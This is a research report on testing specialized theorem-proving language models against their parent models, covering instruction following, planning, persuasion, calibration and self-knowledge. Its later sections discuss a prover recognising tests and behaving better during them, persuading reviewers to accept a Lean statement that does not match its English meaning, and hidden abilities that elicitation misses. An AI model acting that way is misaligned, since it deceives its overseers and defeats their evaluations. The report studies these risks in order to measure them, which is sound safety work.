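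The instructions that come before the question matter too. For models without a prompt of their own, Jiang and colleagues used a standard one that describes the model as an expert in Lean 4 and requests complete Lean code. *MechGeo* (2026), a study of geometry proofs, ran Goedel-Prover-V2-8B with the prompt released alongside the model. Reusing a prompt of this kind in a chat test would instruct the model to write Lean, so the test should use an ordinary assistant prompt, and then a second version that forbids code.

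A prover might ignore the ban, since Goedel-Prover-V2 skipped tools even when Chung and colleagues explicitly told it to use them. That would be a failure to follow instructions, but it wouldn't show that the model can't converse. The next step is to add a few short exchanges with plain English replies to the prompt, and to give the parent the same examples. If the prover's score then rises from, say, 10% to 60% with no change to its weights, the format caused much of the original loss. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) can measure the habit itself, because it tests whether models can follow instructions that go against the conventions of their training.

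The program that extracts the answer can also cause errors. *MechGeo* took the last block of Lean code in each reply, or the whole reply if there was none. This works for proofs, but in a chat test it would discard a good English answer that came before some unnecessary code. Researchers should keep the full replies and have someone grade a random sample by hand, without knowing which model wrote them. The sample should include both parent and prover, because the program may miss a larger share of good answers from one than from the other.

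A prover may also keep reasoning until it runs out of tokens. *MechGeo* allowed 16,384 tokens per attempt, far more than many chat tests do. The prover and its parent should have the same generous limit, and the results should include the share of replies cut off by it. If that share is large for the prover and small for the parent, the score is a poor measure of conversational ability.

Many chat tests use AI judges, which tend to favor longer replies and can change their choice between two replies depending on the order they see them in. A prover that opens every answer with a detailed plan might gain or lose points for style alone. Researchers can show the judge each pair of replies in both orders and check how often it agrees with people who graded them.

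The remaining settings, such as temperature, should also match. *FormalProofBench* (2026) gives each model its provider's default sampling settings, which is sensible for comparing products. But a parent model and its prover may have different defaults, which could account for part of the gap between them.

These controls leave many choices open, and trying many prompts on the test itself would favor whichever model got more attention. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, avoids this. Its staff choose the surrounding software and fix spurious failures on a small development set, then run the model on a separate test set. A prover study could spend the same effort on each model using 50 practice prompts, then keep the settings unchanged for the test.

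### What the conversation tests measure

The most practical place to start is IFEval. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced this set of 541 prompts, each containing one or more of 25 kinds of instruction, such as writing 450 to 500 words or using no commas. A program can check whether the model followed the instructions, so the test doesn't use an AI judge.

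It can be scored in four ways. The prompt-level score counts a prompt only if the reply follows every instruction in it, while the instruction-level score counts each instruction separately. Both can be strict or loose. Loose scoring also tries versions of the reply without its asterisks, first line or last line, and accepts the reply if any version passes. A reply can therefore pass despite an opening like "Sure, here it is", but loose scoring doesn't help if the model replies with a page of Lean.

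IFEval scores depend heavily on which measure is used. GPT-4 scored 76.9% on the strict prompt-level measure and 85.4% on the loose instruction-level one, while PaLM 2 S, a weaker model, scored 43.1% and 59.1%. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) reports the average of all four IFEval measures. A prover's score from one paper therefore can't be compared with its parent's score from another unless both papers used the same measure.

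A reply can pass IFEval without answering the prompt, which matters more for provers than for most models. For a question about who built the first artificial ice rink, the scoring program checks only that the answer has fewer than 487 words. The theorem `swap_sum` from the start of this report would pass, as it would for a prompt whose only rule was to avoid commas. One control is to score `swap_sum` as the reply to every prompt, which shows how many points a model can get without answering any of them. Someone should also read a sample of the prover's passing replies to check whether they are about the right subject.

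IFEval is now old and fairly easy, but it can still be useful for finding losses, because the score of a parent that does well on it has plenty of room to fall. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) describes IFBench as a harder successor with 58 kinds of constraint. IFBench is the better choice when the parent already has a nearly perfect IFEval score and the expected loss is small. Neither test measures whether a reply is helpful or pleasant to read. FollowBench comes closer because it includes instructions about style and situation, but it needs an AI judge.

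Following an instruction is also only a small part of conversation, which requires keeping track of what both sides have said. MT-Bench, from 2023, has 80 questions with one follow-up each, and an AI judge scores every reply from 1 to 10. GPT-4 averaged about 9 when the test came out, so it no longer separates the best models, but it would still reveal a collapse. For a prover, the most useful number is how much further its score falls on the follow-up than its parent's does:

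extra loss = (parent's follow-up − parent's first reply) − (prover's follow-up − prover's first reply)

Suppose the parent scores 8.5 on the first turn and 8.2 on the second, while the prover scores 6.0 and then 4.0. The prover's extra loss is −0.3 − (−2.0) = 1.7 points, which suggests that it has trouble with the conversation as well as with single replies. But two turns make a very short conversation, and a prover that handles them might still lose track of the conversation after ten.

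In CoQA, the model reads a passage and answers a series of questions that depend on earlier ones, such as "Who found the cat?" followed by "What color was it?" The usual score, F1, measures how many words the answer shares with a reference answer. If the reference is "white" and the model's output is "The cat was white", the scoring ignores "the", and one of the three remaining words matches. Precision is 1/3, recall is 1, and F1 is 0.5. A long explanation that ends in the right answer would score close to zero.

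This makes CoQA the least informative of these tests for a prover, at least with automatic grading. Huan and colleagues' base model scored only 10% on it, probably more because of the form of its answers than because it read poorly. If a person graded the answers, CoQA would be a reasonable test of whether a model can follow references across several turns.

### How small a loss the test can detect

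Suppose a parent gets 70% of the 541 IFEval prompts right on the strict prompt-level measure. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in that score, is:

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 541) ≈ 0.0197, or about 2 points

If we treat the prover's score as a separate measurement with a similar standard error, the standard error of the difference is √2 times as large, about 2.8 points. The true loss would then have to be about 7.8 points for a study to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level.

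A paired test does better because both models answer the same prompts. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends analyzing the differences question by question in this way. Prompts that both models pass, or both fail, tell us nothing about which is better. Let b be the number that only the parent passes and c the number that only the prover passes. The loss is (b − c) / 541, and McNemar's test checks whether it is larger than chance would explain:

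z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

A z above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level. Suppose the parent alone passes 65 prompts and the prover alone passes 43, so the models differ on 108 prompts, a fifth of the total. Then z = 22 / √108 ≈ 2.12, so the prover's net loss of 22 prompts, or 4.1 points, is significant, though a net loss of 20 would not be.

The table shows how the smallest detectable loss depends on how often the models differ. The losses are in percentage points.

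| Prompts where only one model passes | Smallest observed loss that is significant | True loss with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| 20% | 4.1 | 5.4 |
| 30% | 4.8 | 6.6 |
| 42% | 5.7 | 7.8 |

The last row is what we would expect if the two models' results were unrelated, in which case the paired test has no advantage. Running the parent twice and checking how often its results differ gives an idea of which row applies. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this kind of comparison as a null test, since any "loss" it finds must be noise. It also uses positive controls, which are cases with a known difference that the method should find.

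IFEval can therefore detect a collapse like the one in Goedel-Prover-V2's tool calls, but not a loss of about one point, the average loss LongCat-Flash-Prover showed in its general tests. Detecting even a 2-point loss would take about 3,900 prompts if the models differed on a fifth of them. Sampling several replies to each prompt also makes small losses easier to detect. In an example with 164 questions, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) shows that averaging repeated answers can reduce the standard error of a paired comparison from about 4 points to 1 or 2.

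A prover that ties with its parent could still have lost some ability. If each model passed 54 prompts that the other failed, the measured loss would be zero, but the 95% confidence interval would run from a loss of 3.8 points to a gain of 3.8. Anyone who wants to show that a prover is as good as its parent should decide in advance how large a loss would matter, then collect enough data to rule out a loss that large.

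Treating related results as independent can make the data look more precise than they are. Results for several instructions in one prompt aren't independent because they share a single reply, and neither are results for reworded versions of one question. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites a finding that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40% to 60% too small. *evalci* (2026) reanalyzed a public comparison of models and found that a third of the differences between adjacent models in the ranking were not statistically significant.

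### Formal planning and travel planning

Planning tests usually give the model a starting situation, a goal and a set of allowed actions. In Blocksworld, as *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) describes it, the model has to rearrange stacks of lettered blocks by picking up, putting down, stacking and unstacking them. It can hold only one block at a time and can't move a block that has another on top. A program can check that every action in the plan is legal and that the plan reaches the goal.

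PlanBench, the best-known collection of such tasks for language models, includes Blocksworld problems with at most five blocks, each solvable in 16 steps or fewer. Early models failed at them, and many researchers concluded that language models couldn't plan. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) describes how quickly that debate has shifted. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) used 360 new tasks from eight domains, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. They wrote the tasks in PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, and repeated the test with every meaningful name replaced by a random string. The table shows how many tasks each system solved.

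| System | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planning program) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |

The random names would help test whether proof training leaves a model good with symbols but worse at using what it knows about trucks and elevators. If it does, the prover should fall further behind its parent on ordinary names than on random ones. The test should also include plans written in both PDDL and English. PDDL looks more like Lean than English does, so a prover might write a correct plan in PDDL but be unable to give the same plan in an English sentence.

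These tasks are probably too hard for most open provers. DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, solved 44% of them. If a 32-billion-parameter parent solved only 5%, the tasks could barely show whether the prover trained from it had become worse at planning. PlanBench is of little use for measuring frontier models in 2026, but it may suit small provers and their parents. *Search, Fail, Recover* covers a wider range of difficulty, with problems that have 3 to 12 blocks and plans of 3 to 39 steps.

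When a prover fails to produce a plan, *ACPBench* (2024) can help locate the problem. It breaks planning into seven kinds of question, such as whether an action is possible in a given situation and whether a sequence of actions reaches the goal. A model that answers these well but can't write a plan probably understands the actions but has trouble searching for a sequence that works. The answer format needs checking here too.

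Travel planning is closer to what people ask an assistant to do. In TravelPlanner, a benchmark from 2024, the model must plan a trip of several days that fits a budget and meets requests such as a hotel that accepts pets. A program checks these requirements and some common-sense ones, such as not eating at the same restaurant twice. GPT-4 met all of them in 0.6% of cases when it also had to look up the information, but this result is too old to be much of a guide to current models. The version that puts the flights, hotels and restaurants in the prompt is better for testing a prover, because a model that has stopped calling tools would fail the other version before it had planned anything.

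### Longer tasks and the time horizon

METR's time horizon measures how well a model completes longer tasks as an agent. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced it as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR times skilled people on each task, runs the model six times, and fits a curve in which success becomes less likely as the human time t increases:

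probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵏ)

Here h is the time horizon and k determines how steeply success falls. When t equals h, the probability is one half. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November and reported that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added longer and more open-ended tasks, and models did worse on work that needed judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

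The time horizon would be a poor first test for a prover. Its tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the model has to use tools throughout. Goedel-Prover-V2 rarely calls a tool, so it would fail almost all of them even if it could plan well. It would make more sense to test the version that Chung and colleagues repaired, alongside Qwen3-32B in the same software.

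Even then, a large change in the horizon could come from a small change in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. A prover's horizon could therefore fall tenfold, from 30 minutes to 3, even if the prover had become only slightly less capable. A tenfold fall from 5 hours to 30 minutes would be much more serious.

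The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in these times as large as the typical variation between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. METR (2026) also found that correcting a mistake in its own analysis lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Since such errors would affect a parent and its prover in similar ways, the ratio between their horizons should be more reliable than either horizon, and comparing their success on each task would be more reliable still.

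### Splitting a proof and planning actions

Provers already do something that looks like planning. In its sketch mode, *LongCat-Flash-Prover* first outlines a proof as a set of lemmas, smaller theorems that together establish the main one, and then proves each lemma. With Lean available and the same limit of 32 attempts, sketching raised its score on PutnamBench from 10.4% to 28.9%. But being good at breaking up a proof doesn't necessarily make a model good at planning a project.

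But a lemma stays true once it has been proved. When Xie and colleagues tested single proof steps, they let the model use the statements of all the earlier ones, since nothing later in a proof can make them false. Actions in a plan, however, can change what is true. If a truck has to take a package from Paris to London and drives to London first, it can no longer load the package in Paris. A planner therefore has to keep track of the situation after every action, while a prover can simply add each lemma to its list.

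Mistakes can also be harder to undo in planning than in proof. A prover can throw away a failed lemma and start again, but a traveler who has missed the last train has to plan from the station. Standard Blocksworld tests only part of this, because the model is given the full state at the start and only its own actions change that state. In a simple extension, the tester would stop the model halfway through its plan, tell it that someone has moved a block, and ask for a new plan. The same program could check the new plan.

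There is little evidence that skill with proofs carries over to planning. GPT-5 solved 205 planning tasks, up from GPT-4.1's 20, and Corrêa and colleagues think the improvement probably came from GPT-5's training on reasoning problems. That training presumably included mathematics, but the two models differ in many other ways. Huan and colleagues' models did much better on *ACPBench* after training only on mathematics, though most of that gain was probably due to answer format. *Analysis of Optimality* argues that Blocksworld has the same structure as finding the right path out of a central point in a graph. Choosing a useful first lemma may be a similar problem, but even if it is, a model might not use the same skill for both.

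A direct test would train two provers from the same parent model on the same theorems, one to outline lemmas first and the other to write whole proofs. Both would then take the Blocksworld test with the moved block, in English and with a few examples to show the expected format. If the prover trained on outlines planned better, that would be good evidence of a link between splitting proofs into lemmas and planning. If it proved more theorems but planned no better, its skill at splitting proofs would be little evidence of its ability to plan in a changing world.

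## How to test persuasion and self-knowledge in a prover

Persuasion and self-knowledge are probably the most important abilities to test when the concern is a dangerous prover. A persuasive prover might convince a reviewer to accept a theorem that doesn't mean what the reviewer thinks. A prover that recognized a test might behave better during it than afterwards. As of early December 2026, no specialized prover seems to have a published score for either ability. Recent tests of provers cover only mathematics. They include *MathAdv* and *SorryDB* (2026), which uses unfinished proofs from real Lean projects. But researchers have tested both abilities in general models, and most of their methods would work on a prover with some changes.

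### Measuring changes of opinion

The standard persuasion experiment measures people's opinions before and after a conversation. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* with 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political view from 0 to 100, exchanged 2 to 10 messages with a model instructed to change their mind, then rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation, since ratings can shift for other reasons. If the persuaded group ended at 61 on average and the control group at 52, the effect would be 9 points.

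The older of two GPT-4o versions in the study moved opinions by 8.6 points and the newer one by 11.8. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. A conversation with GPT-4o also moved opinions 41% more than a 200-word message it had written, so testing a prover only on short essays would miss some of its ability to persuade.

Larger models were slightly more persuasive, and a tenfold increase in training compute was associated with a gain of 1.59 points. Post-training, meaning all training after general pretraining, could matter more. The two versions of GPT-4o were thought to be the same size, yet they differed by 3.50 points in a direct comparison, slightly more than the 3.19 points Hackenburg and colleagues would expect from a hundredfold increase in compute.

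A prover is the same size as its parent but has very different post-training, so it could be much less persuasive. The study doesn't show how much less, because every model in it had learned to hold a conversation and none had been post-trained mainly on proofs. The researchers had trained most of the open models on 100,000 general conversations, and developers had already trained the remaining models as assistants.

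Another of their results suggests that a model can be more persuasive than its usual replies indicate. Supervised fine-tuning of open models on about 9,000 highly persuasive conversations had no clear effect. But the models became more persuasive when they generated at least 12 replies at each turn and a second model picked the one it predicted would persuade best. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's effect from about 6 points to about 9, matching the older GPT-4o. The method didn't change the small model's weights, so the model could already write the better replies. A prover might likewise write a persuasive reply occasionally, and a test that samples only one reply per turn would probably miss it.

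In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Hackenburg says very small models can match huge ones after fine-tuning. But a fine-tuned GPT-4o chose the replies, so a large model contributed to the small model's result.

One could test how proof training affects persuasion by training a prover and its parent on the same 100,000 general conversations, then measuring how much each changes people's opinions. If they changed opinions equally, proof training probably left the necessary knowledge and arguments in place. The result would be weak evidence about whether the prover had kept its ability to converse, since the extra training would have retaught that ability.

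Researchers can do some of the testing before recruiting participants. Across the persuasion strategies in the 2025 study, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with an increase in persuasion of about 0.30 points. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier experiment with 24 models and 25,982 people, in which larger models seemed to be more persuasive because their messages were coherent and on topic. Researchers could therefore start by checking whether a prover's messages are coherent and on topic, and counting the checkable claims in them. A prover that answers in Lean would fail this check, and researchers would then apply the format controls described for conversation tests. If the prover matched its parent, an experiment with people would be worth paying for, because a list of facts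 can still be a poor argument.

### Comparing models with human persuaders

Other experiments compare models with people. In the simplest, each participant reads one argument by either a person or a model, and the researchers compare how far opinions move. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) instead reports four experiments with 18,978 live conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. The control group chatted with a model about a neutral topic. The table shows the results for political opinions, in points on the 100-point scale.

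| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and they chose the issues and researched them in advance. For the coaching, they practiced against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money to charity.

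Much of the AI's advantage came from how much it could write. It averaged 294 words per reply, while the debaters averaged 54. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. A prover could lose to its parent on a persuasion test just because it writes shorter replies. Limiting the parent to the prover's usual length would show how much of the gap comes from the amount of text.

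These experiments also give an idea of how many conversations a test would need. With about 1,000 conversations for each group of human persuaders, the margin of error on the AI's lead was 1.5 points. A similarly precise comparison between a prover and its parent would have about an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point loss. That is enough to detect a large loss, but if the parent's effect was 8 points, the test could miss the loss of a fifth of it.

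Comparing a prover with people can't replace comparing it with its parent, and it is harder to do fairly. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared conversations with four models to 30-to-60-second videos of human advocates, so any difference could come partly from the medium. It also measured the share of conversations in which the model agreed to argue the assigned side, which would be a useful measure for provers. That share was 100% for the general models.

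Strong results in experiments like these don't mean that a model would have as much influence in ordinary use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), one open conversation with an AI assistant moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, while eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved the estimated vote by only 1 percentage point, with a margin of error of about 2.7 points either way. Participants in the usual experiments have agreed to discuss the issue, which makes persuasion easier. This makes those experiments better for detecting whether a prover has kept the ability to persuade.

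### AI judges and laboratory tests

Experiments with thousands of people are slow and expensive, so researchers sometimes have an AI judge play the listener or rate the messages. For the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a rater on 56,283 conversations to predict how far people's beliefs would change. Choosing the replies it rated highest made the open models 2.32 points more persuasive to real people, but the average gain for developers' own assistants was only 0.63 points. A judge trained on an assistant's replies may be even less reliable on a prover's, so researchers would need to check it against people first.

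Google DeepMind uses people and an AI judge to test for harmful manipulation, which it defines as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's reasoning. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, in conversations about public policy, investments and health. The control group read cards that favored one side. Participants gave their opinions before and after, then had a chance to act on them, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

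The researchers told the model either to use manipulative tactics or just to pursue a hidden goal without deceiving anyone. An AI judge checked the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the model had instructions to manipulate and in 8.8% when it didn't. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed policy beliefs or got people to act. Counting manipulative tactics is therefore a poor substitute for measuring persuasion.

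Results also varied by subject. In the health experiment, the version without manipulative instructions was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's existing preferences. A prover's score on political issues might therefore be weak evidence of its ability to influence the people who check its proofs.

A more relevant test would ask mathematicians how likely it is that a Lean statement matches its English description. They would answer before and after reading a prover's argument that the two match, and half the statements would contain a subtle mismatch. A control group would read a neutral explanation instead. If the argument raised confidence in the mismatched statements more than the neutral explanation did, the prover would have persuaded mathematicians of something false. A prover could do this without being persuasive on other topics, such as taxes.

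xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also includes an assessment of harmful manipulation. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would argue for harmful positions. Recent GPT and Claude models almost never did, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request. Because this test counts attempts to persuade, a prover could score well on it just by answering in Lean.

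Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists harmful manipulation among the risks it assesses before first releasing a new frontier model. It requires a new assessment of a later version only if that version has gained abilities that could undermine the earlier case for the model's safety. A prover trained from a model that Google had already assessed might therefore never get its own manipulation test.

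### Four kinds of self-knowledge

A model's self-knowledge includes knowing which problems it can solve, knowing facts about itself as an AI, recognizing its situation, and reporting its internal states. These abilities need separate tests because a model may be good at one and bad at another.

Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its actual success. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks before trying it. They turned off reasoning so that models couldn't solve a task before giving an estimate. Every model was overconfident, but most could tell to some extent which tasks they would solve, as measured by AUROC. AUROC is the chance that a task the model solved had a higher estimate than a task it failed, so random estimates would score 0.5. More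 capable models didn't generally have higher AUROCs, although successive Claude models improved.

An AI model's self-knowledge includes facts such as which model it is and who made it. Laine and colleagues' Situational Awareness Dataset (2024) tests these facts and other kinds of self-knowledge. *From Imitation to Introspection* (2024) describes seven categories of task, with some questions tailored to particular models. A prover would need its own answer key for the tailored questions. If a prover trained from Qwen3 replies that it is Qwen3, its answer was right for its parent model. Scoring replies against both the prover's key and its parent's would show whether the prover has lost its self-description or kept an outdated one.

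A model can learn its own name from training data without examining itself. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) looked for facts that a model couldn't have learned this way. They asked models to predict something about their own reply to a prompt, such as its second character. After training on examples of its own behavior, Llama 3.1 70B was right 48.5% of the time. GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama's behavior correctly only 31.8% of the time after training on the same examples. GPT-4o predicted its own behavior correctly 49.4% of the time, while Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6% of the time. Each model therefore seems to have had some information about itself that the other couldn't get from the examples.

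The models failed when the reply was long, for instance when they had to predict the main character's name in a story they would write. This is a problem for provers, because Goedel-Prover-V2 often reasons at length before it writes any Lean. If we asked it which tactic its proof would begin with, the answer might be as hard to predict as the character's name.

A model's situational awareness includes its ability to tell a test from real use. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) gives an example from the Situational Awareness Dataset, in which the model sees a request for a lecture on project planning and answers with a letter for "testing" or "deployment". In *EvalDetectBench* (2026), 12 models judged whether transcripts came from tests, with an AUROC above 0.75. An earlier benchmark with 1,000 transcripts found scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agent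 transcripts. These results show that a model can recognize a test when asked, but not that it considers the question without being asked.

A prover could take a version of the test written entirely in Lean. Half the problems would come from benchmarks and half from unfinished proofs in real projects, and the prover would label the source of each with one letter. The two sources differ in style and subject, so a simple program that counts words should try the same task. The prover would have to do clearly better than the program to show that it recognized more than surface features.

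Researchers can also look for this distinction inside the model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes like Kaleem's distinguished test prompts from real ones in all six models, with an AUROC above 0.7. This method would work even on a prover that never writes English. But a probe might be picking up the same surface features as the word-counting program, and a model can contain information it never uses.

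The ability to report internal states is the hardest kind of self-knowledge to test, because a model can imitate how people describe their thoughts. Lindsey (2026) got around this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* by changing the internal state directly. To create an "all caps" signal, Lindsey recorded a model's internal activity on text in capital letters and subtracted its activity on a control prompt. Lindsey then added the signal to the model's activity during a conversation and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 reported such a thought and connected it with shouting before it had written anything that could have given the answer away. The best models noticed and named the injected concept about 20% of the time.

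Lindsey requires a model's report of its internal state to be accurate, to depend on that state, and not to come from the model reading its own output. The model must also represent the state as its own in some way, rather than just say the injected word automatically. The experiments give only indirect evidence for this last requirement. Some older Claude models were reluctant to take part, and versions that had not been trained to refuse requests did better. A prover could likewise fail because proof training had made it less willing to answer such questions.

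A prover could also answer this test with single letters, first choosing yes or no and then picking the injected word from a list of five. The prompt in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) states that half the trials are controls with no injection, and a prover's test should include such controls. If the prover answered yes on 30% of the injected trials and 27% of the controls, it would have shown almost no ability to detect injections.

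### A forecasting test for provers

Calibration is the easiest kind of self-knowledge to test in a prover, because Lean can check the results. The prover would state its chance of proving each of 200 theorems and then try to prove them. Each forecast and each attempt should be in a separate conversation, and the instructions should say how many attempts and tokens the prover will get. To keep it from working out the proof first, the prompt could end with the start of a Lean definition:

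```
def chanceOfSuccess : Nat :=
```

The prover would only have to add a number from 0 to 100, which suits a model that tends to write Lean. The evaluators would read the first number and ignore anything after it.

The Brier score measures how far the forecasts were from what happened. Each outcome counts as 1 if Lean accepted the proof and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

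Lower scores are better. Here is an example with five theorems.

| Theorem | Forecast | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.8 | 0 | 0.64 |
| C | 0.6 | 1 | 0.16 |
| D | 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 |
| E | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 |

The errors add up to 0.91, so the Brier score is 0.91 / 5 = 0.182. The prover proved two of the five theorems, so its forecasts were better than forecasting its overall success rate of 0.4 every time, which would have scored 0.24. Forecasting 0.9 every time would have scored 0.49, which is worse than the 0.25 for always forecasting 0.5.

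The same forecasts show that the prover was overconfident by 14 percentage points, because they average 0.54 but it proved only 40% of the theorems. To compute AUROC, we compare the forecast for each success with the forecast for each failure. The success had the higher forecast in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A prover can have a high AUROC and a bad Brier score if it ranks the theorems well but makes every forecast too high.

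The evaluators should use trial runs to pick theorems that the prover proves about half the time overall, then score the forecasts against new attempts. Forecasts are hard to judge when successes are rare. In *SorryDB*, Goedel-Prover-V2-32B solved 2.7% of the problems with one attempt each and 11.3% with 32. Forecasting 2.7% for every problem would give a Brier score of about 0.026 for single attempts, which looks excellent but shows no knowledge of which problems the prover can solve. At that rate, 200 theorems would yield only five or six successes, and the margin of error on an AUROC of 0.7 would be about 0.25, so the result could easily be due to chance. With 100 successes and 100 failures, the margin would be about 0.07.

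Comparing the prover with its parent, Qwen3-32B, requires different problems, because the parent's Lean proofs almost never compile and it could do well by forecasting failure every time. Contest questions with numerical answers would suit both models better. The evaluators could choose questions that each model gets right about half the time, so that the prover doesn't look better or worse just because its questions were easier or harder to forecast.

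A prover could also forecast well by knowing which theorems are hard for everyone. To check this, one could train another model on the prover's past successes and failures and have it forecast the same 200 theorems. As in Binder and colleagues' experiment, the prover would have to beat the other model to show that it knew something about itself in particular. The prover should get the same training examples, since otherwise the other model would have an unfair advantage.

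Another check would be to train the prover on more inequalities until it proves them more often, without telling it that it has improved. If its forecasts for new inequalities rose about as much as its success rate, and its other forecasts stayed the same, that would suggest its forecasts follow its actual ability. But the prover might also have learned that people train provers on what they want them to prove, so the other model should be told about the extra training too.

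One could also ask the prover for a second forecast after a failed attempt. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 has responded to failure by questioning the problem itself, but a useful forecast should distinguish a false theorem from one that needs another try. Given the same attempts, the prover would have to forecast more accurately than a program like the one in *Optimizing the Cost-Quality Tradeoff of Agentic Theorem Provers in Lean* (2026), which predicts success from earlier attempts. That program predicted a higher chance of success when the failed proofs were similar but had different errors, perhaps because the model had a sound plan and was failing only on details.

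Some provers may not be able to express confidence as a number, but they could accept or decline a contract on each theorem with a single letter. Barkan and colleagues also offered models contracts of this kind, which paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. With practice, Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept about half the contracts, which was the right share, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed. However, Sonnet's AUROC didn't improve, which means it got no better at distinguishing the contracts it should accept from those it should decline.

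Even excellent forecasts wouldn't show that a prover had the other three kinds of self-knowledge. It could forecast its proofs without knowing that it is an AI or who made it, recognizing that the 200 theorems were a test, or reporting an internal state. It might have learned that it usually fails to prove long statements about certain subjects, much as a teacher can predict which exam questions a student will miss. Binder and colleagues tested their self-predicting models on the Situational Awareness Dataset. The models improved on a task about predicting their own tokens, which resembled their training, but not consistently on anything else.

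## Whether tests can set an upper limit on untargeted abilities

Suppose a prover fails every persuasion test that anyone gives it. It's tempting to conclude that the model can't persuade people, and anyone hoping for a narrow proof writer would like that to be true. But the conclusion needs more than the failures. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. The prover failed all the persuasion tests.
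2. The tests covered the kinds of persuasion that could do harm.
3. The testers brought out the prover's best performance.
4. Nobody will later improve that performance with more training, tools or a second model.
5. So the prover won't be able to persuade anyone in a harmful way.

The testers observed only the first of these, and earlier results give reasons to doubt the assumptions that follow it. Training on a hundred examples restored most of Goedel-Prover-V2's ability to make simple tool calls, so testing it only before that training would have badly underestimated what a user could get from it. A small open model became about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o when a second model picked the best of its replies.

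*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) counts a model as having an ability if some reasonable prompt would bring it out. A reasonable prompt is one that doesn't supply the ability itself. For translating French words, telling the model to act as a professional translator is reasonable, but giving it a French dictionary isn't. By that definition, a claim that a model lacks an ability is false if even one reasonable prompt would bring it out, whether or not anyone has found that prompt.

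Their definition deliberately leaves out abilities that appear only after fine-tuning. That makes sense for a model that people can only prompt, but the weights of Goedel-Prover-V2 are public, so anyone can train it further. A useful upper limit for such a model has to include the conditions under which it holds. For example, the limit might be that the prover succeeds in at most 5% of attempts without tools, after training on up to 1,000 examples.

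### What 300 failures rule out

Chance alone leaves a good deal of room for a hidden ability. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the probability that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this falls to 0.05:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

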